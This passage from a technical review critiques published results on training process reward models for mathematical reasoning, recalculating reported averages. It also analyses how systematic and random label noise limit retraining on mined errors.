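Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide four solvers: two open-weight GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Gemma 3 models from Google. They sampled up to five candidates for each step. The strongest trained competitor was ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on labels from tree search. The next table gives each solver's accuracy with APRM and, in brackets, the difference from ReST-MCTS. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores.

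| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.4 (−0.2) | 91.0 (0.0) | 91.4 (−1.8) | 80.0 (−1.4) | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | 70.3 (+1.2) | 73.0 (+4.7) | 74.4 (+4.1) | 53.1 (+2.4) | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 89.4 (+5.1) | 90.4 (+5.7) | 90.7 (+6.4) | 44.0 (+3.7) | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | 94.5 (+3.5) | 93.6 (+2.3) | 91.9 (+1.3) | 65.7 (+3.1) | +2.6 |
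| AMC | 70.7 (+3.3) | 68.0 (+2.0) | 60.8 (−0.4) | 21.6 (+1.4) | +1.6 |
| Average | 83.3 (+2.6) | 83.2 (+2.9) | 81.8 (+1.9) | 52.9 (+1.8) | +2.3 |

APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, but did better on most of the others. This supports the claim that training against a generator helps with unfamiliar problems. However, the average gain is 2.3 points, not the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. They also report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, but the difference in scores is 3.1. The 5.3 is close to the gain on OlympiadBench, so they may have listed it under the wrong benchmark.

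The largest discrepancy is for Gemma-3-27B. ReST-MCTS beats Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several possible next steps, on four of the five benchmarks and trails by 0.9 points on the fifth. The individual scores average 79.9 for ReST-MCTS and 77.8 for Tree of Thoughts, a 2.2-point lead, although the published averages put ReST-MCTS 7.6 points behind. Juneja and colleagues cite that deficit as evidence that PRMs trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers grow, but the individual scores do not support this conclusion.

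The AIME25 and AMC headings may also be swapped. AIME25 has 30 problems, but the column where all the prompting methods' scores are multiples of one-thirtieth is labelled AMC. If they are swapped, the average gain in that column is about half a problem. The comparison includes no margins of error.

On SciBench, a set of college science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points overall. With Gemma-3-12B as the solver, however, APRM scored 43.2%, below Tree of Thoughts at 47.6%. With the same solver, APRM's relative gain over ReST-MCTS was between 3% and 4% in each of ten subjects. Gains this uniform are unusual, and Juneja and colleagues do not explain them.

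The PRM also served as a reward for training Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems. Average accuracy on the same five benchmarks reached 56.9%, compared with 52.5% using ReST-MCTS and 49.8% using only final-answer correctness. The PRM's part of the reward was the sum of its step scores, which favours longer solutions. For example, twelve steps scored at 0.8 each total 9.6, more than the 7.76 from eight steps scored at 0.97 each.

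### The comparison with PRM800K

Juneja and colleagues tested how well APRM and other methods agreed with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1, according to a chart without a table of values. This is useful evidence because people labelled errors that a model had made unprompted. But the test measures judgements of individual steps, and a PRM can judge steps well overall and still often miss the first error.

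They also trained a PRM on fixed human-labelled data, following Lightman and colleagues. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, this PRM averaged 66.0%, more than 17 points below APRM. That gap is hard to trust because all ten of the PRM's scores with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B are multiples of five, which suggests rounding or estimation.

The PRM listed as "Hard Neg." for two of the solvers may be a closer comparison with mining. APRM led it by 3.3 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 with Gemma-3-27B. The APRM paper doesn't describe how that PRM was trained, so we can't tell from this lead whether planted errors are more useful than mined ones.

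### What the gains depend on

Training two models against each other can be unstable, since each update changes the problem that the other model faces. APRM uses two main safeguards. An entropy bonus rewards varied output, which discourages the generator from repeating one successful trick. The optimiser, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), uses the previous gradient as well as the current one to reduce cycling. If z stands for the parameters of both models, F(z) for the gradients and η for the learning rate, the update is

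z(t + 1) = z(t) − η[2F(z(t)) − F(z(t − 1))].

Juneja and colleagues removed these safeguards in tests with GPT-OSS-20B. The averages below, again recalculated, cover MATH500, JEEBench and OlympiadBench.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full APRM | 84.7% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.4% |
| Without OGDA | 78.7% |
| Without either | 77.9% |
| ReST-MCTS | 81.3% |

APRM performs worse than ReST-MCTS when either safeguard is removed, so training against a generator did not help by itself. Without ablations that use a fixed generator or train the PRM only on the newest errors, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from training the two models against each other and how much from having many planted errors.

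A larger generator seemed to help more than a larger PRM, and enlarging both raised accuracy by about 3.8 points. Size alone may not explain the result, because the larger model was Llama-2-13B, which is older than Llama-3.1-8B and generally weaker at mathematics.

Juneja and colleagues also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and argue that the safeguards make training converge to it. They do not claim to find this equilibrium in practice. Their convergence argument assumes that the whole game is stable if each player's own objective is well behaved, which may not hold when each player's choices strongly affect the other's reward. Even at an equilibrium, the PRM would only have adapted to this generator and this oracle's labels.

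### Failures on theorem preconditions

APRM repeatedly missed steps that apply a theorem where its conditions do not hold. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B used the alternating series test on the series whose nth term is

(−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n,

where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate from term to term, but here they change in blocks: three negative terms, then five positive, then seven negative. The PRM accepted the step.

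Juneja and colleagues correctly identify the invalid step, but they wrongly comment that the series converges conditionally. It diverges, because each block sums to about 2 in absolute value, however far along the series it is, and so the running total keeps rising and falling by about 2.

In another example, a solver applied Jensen's inequality to x / (1 + x²) for positive numbers that add up to 3. This step requires the function to be concave, but it is concave only up to √3, and one of the numbers could be larger. The conclusion is still true because x / (1 + x²) never exceeds 1/2, so a check of the final answer would miss the invalid step.

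Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator may be too small to write errors of this kind. On the project page for *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja also says the oracle's design could be improved. The oracle may also be part of the problem. It checks preconditions, but deciding whether a theorem applies can require as much mathematics as judging the step itself. If the oracle often labels these errors as correct steps, even a very capable generator would learn from its rewards not to write them.

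The counting solution contains a related mistake, multiplying two divisors that share a factor. The oracle can detect the resulting change from 12 to 24 because the original step contains the right number. It would have more trouble with a step that keeps the right number but justifies it with a rule that does not apply.

### Other ways to plant an error

*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) has a strong language model rewrite one step of a solution whose final answer is correct. Its filter checks that exactly one step has changed materially and that a program can still read the solution. The filter does not check that the new step is wrong, so the true claim about divisibility by 2 could pass.

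The unchanged steps can also reveal the error. If step 5 now says "divisible by 24" but step 6 still counts eight numbers, a model can find the altered step by noticing the mismatch, without knowing the correct rule. Li, Sun and Zhao use these examples to train the model that writes solutions, not a separate PRM. Leaving out the rewritten steps lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 63.0%. They ran each version once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

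Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems by using logic puzzles. They start with a chain of deductions verified by a symbolic prover and plant an error at one step, suited to the rule used there. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the altered step might conclude that the second is false too. For most error types, the prover confirms that the new conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. It then recalculates the later steps as if that conclusion were true. The same procedure on the counting problem would change the overlap from eight to four and the answer from 33 to 37, reproducing the original wrong solution.

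The labels are more reliable than APRM's, but the errors are less varied. Three of the eleven error types confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one", and together they make up 54% of the 20,000 training examples. Another 6% are valid steps that repeat an earlier conclusion, and these would not count as first errors under the definition used for the counting solution.

Chi and Wang used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each logic or language problem. Compared with using the untrained models to choose, this raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B. They report that both PRMs also beat majority voting, but the Llama comparison is unreliable. Its individual majority-vote scores average 60.9%, not the published 57.4%, which would put voting ahead of the PRM. One of those scores is also higher than the reported share of problems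 with any correct solution, which is impossible.

PRISM, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, creates wrong steps by taking a later step from a solution and presenting it as the next one. For instance, "41 − 8 = 33" is true but comes too early if it directly follows the first two steps of a correct counting solution. Together with the pairs of better and worse steps from PRM800K, this gave about 220,000 pairs. The artificial pairs train a PRM to detect missing reasoning, but they contain no false rules unless the original solution did.

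PRISM also discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step above the right one, because training on them is unstable. These pairs are the most serious cases of overrating, and the ones that mining is meant to find. After three rounds of training, PRISM located an average of 65.6% of errors on ProcessBench, up from 61.9%, but the share of flawless solutions it passed fell from 89.1% to 80.3%. Average F1 fell from 73.0 to 72.3, even though PRISM had greatly reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench.

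### Planted and natural errors

A PRM can learn to recognise a planted error by the way it was made. Agrawal and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding synthetic edits, which may leave superficial traces. APRM runs the same risk because people wrote the correct steps in its training data and Llama wrote the wrong ones, so the PRM could partly learn to tell Llama's wording from human wording. The limit on edit distance reduces this risk, and APRM's results with solvers that write all their own steps suggest that it learned more than a difference in style. Adding correct steps that Llama had reworded would remove most of this stylistic cue.

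The generator also gets the same reward for any error that the PRM accepts, however rarely a solver would make it. Suppose one false rule appears in 5% of a solver's wrong solutions and another in 0.1%, and the PRM accepts both. Training the PRM to reject the first would help best-of-N far more, but the generator's reward doesn't favor it. Mining finds the common error more often because it samples from the solver itself.

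Chi and Wang trained a Llama PRM on errors planted in logic puzzles, and its F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. More planted errors clearly helped, even though none came from mathematics, but the low final score shows how limited transfer can be. Juneja and colleagues planted errors in mathematical solutions, which should transfer better, but they did not test APRM on ProcessBench.

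A PRM can help a solver without locating its errors well, so solver accuracy cannot show whether training on planted errors teaches a PRM to locate real ones. A better test would be to train two PRMs from the same base model, one on planted errors and the other on an equal number of human-labelled errors from mined solutions, and compare how often each finds the first error in new hard negatives from several solvers.

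## How label noise limits retraining on mined errors

Every method for locating first errors mislabels some solutions. A PRM can still improve by training on imperfect labels, because mistakes that vary at random largely cancel out. The argument that label noise nevertheless limits retraining has five steps:

1. A PRM that fits its training data well reproduces the error rates of its labels in its scores.
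2. If those rates are the same for all steps, right steps still score higher than wrong ones, and more data makes the ranking more accurate.
3. In practice the rates differ, and some kinds of false step get a "right" label almost every time.
4. Retraining on mined solutions removes the correctly labelled mistakes faster than the mislabelled ones.
5. After a few rounds, most of the remaining hard negatives are ones that the labeller gets wrong, and further rounds achieve little.

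### What a PRM learns from noisy labels

Let a be the share of right steps that a labelling method marks wrong, and b the share of wrong steps that it marks right. For any step, let h be the true probability that the step is right, given the text the PRM can read. The step gets a "right" label either because it is right and the method labels it correctly, or because it is wrong and the method misses the mistake. The probability of a "right" label is therefore

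(1 − a)h + b(1 − h) = b + (1 − a − b)h.

With enough data, a PRM trained with cross-entropy learns this quantity instead of h. Its scores range from b for a step that is certainly wrong to 1 − a for one that is certainly right. The score still rises with h as long as a + b is below 1, so the noise narrows the range of scores without changing their order.

The hard problem used earlier to illustrate rollouts gives a = 0.17 and b = 0.57 with eight rollouts per step. Wrong steps would score 0.57 and right ones 0.83. A cutoff of 0.5 would accept every step, but a cutoff of 0.70, halfway between the two scores, would separate the right steps from the wrong ones.

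Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that, for noise of this kind, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cutoff. They also show that training with a loss adjusted for a and b approaches the best achievable accuracy on the true labels as the amount of training data grows. On a synthetic dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

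Rollout labels easily meet the condition that a + b is below 1. If rollouts succeed with probability p from a right prefix and r from a wrong one, then

1 − a − b = (1 − r)^K − (1 − p)^K,

which is positive whenever p is greater than r, however many rollouts there are. But a small positive value makes learning expensive. In the bound that Natarajan and colleagues derive, the error from having limited data grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − a − b), and that error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. With eight rollouts on the hard problem, 1 − a − b is 0.26, so the bound calls for about 14 times as many labels as clean data would. With 64 rollouts it is 0.001, and the factor is about 700,000. A bound describes the worst case, so the real cost may be much lower.

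Even otherwise harmless label noise can change which solution wins best-of-N. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so that right steps score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. If solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores, an eight-step solution with one wrong step (0.14) beats a flawless 20-step solution (0.12). Ranking by the minimum step score gives the correct order, and so would the product if the scores were first converted back into estimates of h.

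### When the errors depend on the kind of step

The reassuring result needs the same a and b for every step. If the rates differ, a wrong step of one kind scores b₁ and a right step of another kind scores 1 − a₂. The wrong step scores higher whenever

b₁ + a₂ > 1.

This can happen even if a + b is below 1 for each kind separately. Suppose a solver writes two solutions to the counting problem. One makes the false claim about 24, and one rollout in four recovers from it. With eight rollouts, that claim gets a "right" label 90% of the time. The other solution correctly starts by dividing the integers into blocks of 12, but the completer finishes this approach successfully in only one rollout in ten, so that step gets a "right" label 57% of the time. A well-trained PRM would score the false claim at 0.90 and the true step at 0.57. Labelling more such solutions would only make those two estimates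 more precise.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers in general. Its example is a model that learns to predict cancer from biomarkers, using diagnoses that are sometimes wrong. The effect of the wrong diagnoses on the model depends on which patients receive them.

A PRM's scoring errors do less harm to best-of-N selection when they vary between problems than when they vary within one. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, so a PRM that scores every step of a hard problem too low can still choose well. The same PRM does badly on a test that applies one cutoff to every problem. This may partly explain why the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on rollout labels rejected so many flawless Olympiad solutions.

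### Repeated mining

Suppose a labeller systematically mislabels 200 of 1,000 hard negatives. Each round of retraining stops the PRM from overrating 80% of the remaining correctly labelled solutions, but leaves the 200 mislabelled ones unchanged. After one round, the PRM still overrates 160 correctly labelled solutions and all 200 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled share of the solutions it overrates rises from 20% to 56% after one round and 86% after two.

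If the noise were random, each round of labelling would mislabel a different fifth of the solutions, so a solution mislabelled in one round would usually be labelled correctly in the next. The table compares the two cases.

| Rounds of retraining | Systematic noise: still overrated | Share mislabelled | Random noise: still overrated | Share mislabelled next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 20% |
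| 1 | 360 | 56% | 360 | 20% |
| 2 | 232 | 86% | 130 | 20% |
| 3 | 206 | 97% | 47 | 20% |

The two columns look identical in the first round, so a single round of retraining would not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of noise.

Retraining can still produce large gains in this example despite systematic noise. The earlier example's PRM accepts 20% of wrong solutions, which limits best-of-N accuracy to 56%. If the 1,000 hard negatives represent the wrong solutions that the PRM accepts, one round of retraining raises this limit to 78% and a second raises it to 84%, but further rounds cannot raise it above 86%. In later rounds, most of the labelling money goes to solutions that the labeller gets wrong.

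The numbers rest on several assumptions:

- The solver and the search stay the same, so each round draws on the same kinds of mistake.
- The labeller also stays the same, and repeats its mistakes exactly.
- Retraining fixes the same share of the correctly labelled solutions each time and creates no new hard negatives.
- Training on correct labels does nothing for the 200 mislabelled solutions.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a PRM that learns the right rule from correctly labelled solutions may also apply it to mislabelled ones. If 30% of the mislabelled solutions were also fixed in each round, the total would fall to 300 and then 130, and the mislabelled share would rise to 47% and then 75%. The total would no longer level off at a fixed minimum, but the mislabelled share would keep rising as long as the PRM corrected mislabelled mistakes more slowly than the others.

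The example could also be too optimistic. After training on a "right" label for a false step, the PRM may overrate the same false rule in problems where it had previously rejected that rule. A pipeline that adds each round's labels to the old ones counts the mislabelled solutions repeatedly. After three rounds of labelling, 600 of the 1,592 labels (38%) would be wrong, although the labeller got only 20% of the original solutions wrong.

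### Evidence for a ceiling

The clearest sign of a limit comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained PRMs on unfiltered rollout labels. Increasing the training data from 860,000 solutions to 3 million raised F1 only from 40.1 to 40.2. If the noise had been random, the extra data should have reduced its effect.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for such plateaus. Their bound on a PRM's remaining error has two parts,

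C₁ / √N + C₂ / √T,

where N is the effective amount of data, T is the number of training updates, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Noisy labels make each update less reliable, which increases C₂. In a dataset with over three million labelled steps, they argue, the first part is already small, so adding data hardly matters. On this account, random noise alone could produce a plateau, and longer training could lift it.

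Li and colleagues tested this partly by training a PRM on a random quarter of their data for four passes, which gave it about as many updates as one pass through the full dataset. It still finished moderately behind the PRM trained on all the data and began to overfit slightly towards the end. The result shows that the data was highly redundant, but not which kind of noise was responsible. Their theory assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, though they acknowledge that in practice the noise depends on the step.

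*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* provides better evidence of systematic noise. It reports that rollout labels stay far from human labels no matter how many rollouts are used, whereas chance errors in estimating a success rate would shrink with more rollouts.

Its results also suggest that the overall error rate of the labels is a poor guide to the harm they do. Screening the rollouts with a judge raised label accuracy by less than three points, but the F1 of the resulting PRM rose by about 14. The researchers measured label accuracy on different solutions from those they trained on, so the two changes may not correspond exactly. Still, such a large gain in F1 is easier to explain if the judge removed a recurring kind of mistake.

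### PRMs that outperform their labellers

A PRM can be better than the labels it learned from. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data scored 61.2.

The next table compares how many errors the PRM and the judge each located. The last column gives the difference, which is the minimum number of errors that the PRM located but the judge missed. The actual number is higher if the PRM missed any errors that the judge located.

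| Subset | Judge located | PRM located | Share of the judge's misses that the PRM located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 72.0% | at least 25% |
| MATH | 46.3% | 68.0% | at least 40% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 55.7% | at least 28% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% | 55.2% | at least 29% |

Filtering explains part of this. The judge's score covers every solution in the benchmark, but the PRM trained only on solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed. Its training labels were probably much more accurate than the judge's labels as a whole.

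The two labelling methods also used different information, since only the rollouts relied on reference answers. The PRM therefore learned from a judge, a set of completers and an answer key, so comparing it with the judge alone is misleading.

A PRM can correct label errors by generalising, even without a second labeller. Suppose a judge labels 25 very similar steps, each with a 70% chance of being right. If its mistakes are independent, the majority of the labels will be right 98% of the time, and a PRM that treats the steps alike can learn the correct rule. If the judge instead makes the same decision on all 25, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the labels contain no inconsistency for the PRM to learn from.

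In the one direct comparison available, generalisation alone did not make a PRM more accurate than its labeller. A PRM trained only on the judge's labels for 860,000 solutions had an F1 of 46.5, well below the judge's 61.2. That run used less data than the final model, so it does not rule out a PRM outperforming a single labeller, but it suggests that filtering was important.

If a labelling method gets one kind of step wrong more often than right, and correct labels on related steps don't help, then more labels from the same method will not correct the PRM on those steps. The average score on a benchmark can still be high, because such steps may be rare there. Mining makes them more common in the training data, since it keeps selecting whatever the PRM still overrates.

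The table gives some evidence that related steps often help. But the filter had removed many of the judge's wrong labels from the training data, so those labels did not train the PRM against the correct rule. Without the filter they would, and the PRM might correct fewer of them.

### Learning from final answers alone

A PRM can also learn without anyone marking the first error. In the method of Jia and colleagues, called LCA, the PRM estimates for each prefix the probability that it already contains an error. The method combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, and training adjusts the PRM until that prediction matches whether the final answer was wrong. If eₜ is the estimate for the prefix ending at step t, the combined prediction is the weighted average

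Σ wₜeₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(eₜ / τ).

The weights are larger for prefixes that look more suspect, and the temperature τ controls how much larger. A very small τ uses only the highest estimate, and a very large one averages all the estimates.

Using only the highest estimate fits the rule that a solution is wrong if any prefix is. But when Jia and colleagues tried it, the PRM soon learned to evaluate only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to all earlier prefixes. The last prefix contains the whole text, which is enough to predict whether the answer is correct.

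Too high a temperature causes a different problem. Suppose the PRM has located the error in the counting solution perfectly, with estimates of 0 for the first four prefixes and 1 for the last four. With τ = 1, the combined prediction is only 0.73, so training keeps raising the estimates for the four correct prefixes. With τ = 0.2, the prediction is 0.99, so training barely raises them.

Correct solutions counteract this. If other attempts start with the same four steps but use 12 instead of 24 and reach 33, the PRM can learn that the false claim distinguishes the wrong solutions from the correct ones. The proof that LCA finds the true labels assumes that no set of correct prefixes appears almost exclusively in wrong solutions. That assumption is weakest on problems the solver rarely gets right, where rollouts also give misleading labels.

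With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, LCA had an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2, while four methods based on rollout labels scored between 27.8 and 38.1. Jia and colleagues chose τ by its score on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, and without that subset LCA's lead over the best of the four shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. That method also beat LCA on the two hardest subsets. Jia and colleagues' version of SCAN scored 29.1, about half of what SCAN's developers reported using their own data, so the comparison may understate how well rollout labels can work.

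In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on solutions from PRM800K, using the human labels only to mark whether each solution contained an error. It nearly matched a PRM trained on all the step labels. This result may overstate how well the method works, because labelling in PRM800K usually stops at the first mistake. If the training solutions also stopped there, the error would always be in the last step of a wrong solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that LCA still trails PRMs trained on human step labels.

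Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine final answers with a limited number of step labels. For each step, their PRM estimates the probability that it breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. If g(t) is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

g(t) = g(t − 1) × (1 − break) + (1 − g(t − 1)) × repair.

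Suppose a solution miscounts the multiples of 6 and then corrects itself. If the miscount has a break probability of 0.9, g falls from 1 to 0.1. If the correction has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of introducing a new error, g rises back to 0.82. A corrected slip therefore need not keep g low for the rest of the solution. The last value of g depends on every step, so training on the final answer also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps.

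The step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K, and the final answers came from a larger dataset. The table shows what each source contributed with Qwen3-4B as the base model. All figures except the ProcessBench F1 are percentages of problems solved. The last column gives results for a solver trained with the PRM's rewards.

| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 | Trained solver |
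|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Training on step labels as well as final answers improved error location by nearly ten points but made almost no difference to best-of-N. In best-of-N, the PRM ranked each solution by its last score, which suits training on final answers. Accurate first-error labels therefore seem much more important for finding mistakes than for choosing between complete solutions.

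The final-answer labels in this experiment were unusually clean because a language model helped select examples where the answer's correctness probably reflected the reasoning. Ordinary answer checking is less reliable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise for solvers trained on answer correctness, and noise rates of 20% to 30% caused measurable losses. Its experiments trained solvers, not PRMs, but the results are a reason not to treat final-answer labels as free of error.

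Gan and colleagues also tried having a PRM label new steps itself, keeping only its confident predictions. Best-of-N accuracy was 66.1% with this method, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary PRM trained on step labels and 64.4% for a single answer. For four of the six solvers, the PRM improved on a single answer by no more than 0.2 points. However, the solver trained with its rewards improved from 59.0% to 61.8%. Confident predictions are a poor source of labels for hard negatives because the PRM is confident and wrong on those solutions. But the lack of meaningful improvement on four solvers might also come from a fault in the training setup.

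These methods could make use of mined solutions that a consensus filter would discard. If the rollouts and the judge disagree about where the first error is, the wrong final answer still shows that the solution contains one, unless the checker misgraded it. A PRM could train on the error location when the two agree and otherwise on the final answer. Neither group tested this on solutions mined against its own PRM.

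### An experiment to test the argument

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that mines high-scoring wrong solutions, varies the quality of their labels and then tests the retrained PRM under a new search. Existing studies each cover part of this design. Lightman and colleagues retrained their selector but did not vary the labels, and Juneja and colleagues trained against fresh errors but used only one labelling program. The noise-aware study varied the labels on a fixed set of solutions. Cinquin and colleagues compared many kinds of search but kept the PRM fixed.

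A decisive experiment would start with one PRM, one solver and several thousand hard negatives in which experts have located the first error. It would then train copies of the PRM on the same solutions with different labels.

| Labels | What they test |
|---|---|
| Expert labels | the best possible result |
| Automatic labels, partly corrected so that 20% are wrong | systematic noise |
| Expert labels with 20% moved at random | random noise |
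| Only solutions on which rollouts and a judge agree | filtering |
| Final answers only | whether location matters |

The most important comparison is between systematic and random noise. For it to be fair, the labeling mistakes in both sets should match in number and size. If the automatic labels mark 50 errors two steps late, the random set should also have 50 labels that are two steps late, but on solutions chosen at random. The training data for the two PRMs would then differ only in which solutions had the wrong labels.

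After retraining, each PRM needs a new search on problems it has not seen, because rescoring the old hard negatives would show only whether it had learned those examples. The search should vary the number of solutions and include beam search, because Cinquin and colleagues found that scores are less reliable earlier in a solution. It should also include problems unlike the training data, because they found a weaker link between scores and correctness on such problems.

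The experiment must also allow for changes in score scale, because a PRM that scored everything lower would seem to have fewer hard negatives. Setting each PRM's cutoff to accept 90% of correct solutions would prevent this. Experts who don't know which PRM each solution came from would then locate the errors in the new hard negatives.

The experiment would need at least three rounds of retraining, because the two kinds of noise can look the same after one. If the argument is right, the PRM trained with random noise should approach the one trained on expert labels, while the PRM trained with systematic noise stops improving. Most of the hard negatives that remain for the latter should also be kinds that the automatic method mislabels. If the PRM generalises well enough to overcome systematic noise, the number of these hard negatives should keep falling.

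Final accuracy alone would be a weak measure. On 500 problems, the difference between two accuracies near 70% has a margin of error of almost six points if the results are independent. Comparing the PRMs on the same problems would narrow that margin. The mislabelled share of the remaining hard negatives is easier to measure. A sample of 100 gives a margin of at most ten points, enough to distinguish 20% from 56%.

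Starting with the mined solutions in PRM800K would take less work, but a new search with a current solver would produce different labels and different kinds of mistakes.

### Errors in the benchmark labels

Any test of a retrained PRM depends on correct labels for where the errors are. If 10% of the flawed solutions in a benchmark had the wrong step marked, a perfect model would match the labels on only 90% of flawed solutions, and its F1 could not exceed 94.7. Label errors matter more as scores rise, and they matter most on hard solutions, where the experts who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed.

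Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two PRMs. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's solutions have wrong labels. On the correctly labeled solutions, one PRM locates 70% of the errors and another locates 74%. On the mislabeled ones, the first PRM chooses the same wrong step as the annotators half the time, while the second never does. The first would score 68.0% and the second 66.6%, so the better PRM would rank lower. This is most likely when a subtle mistake misleads both people and models, which may well happen with hard negatives.

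A partial remedy is to have experts review each solution where a PRM disagrees with the benchmark, without telling them which mark came from the PRM. They should also review a sample of solutions where the two agree, since both can make the same mistake.
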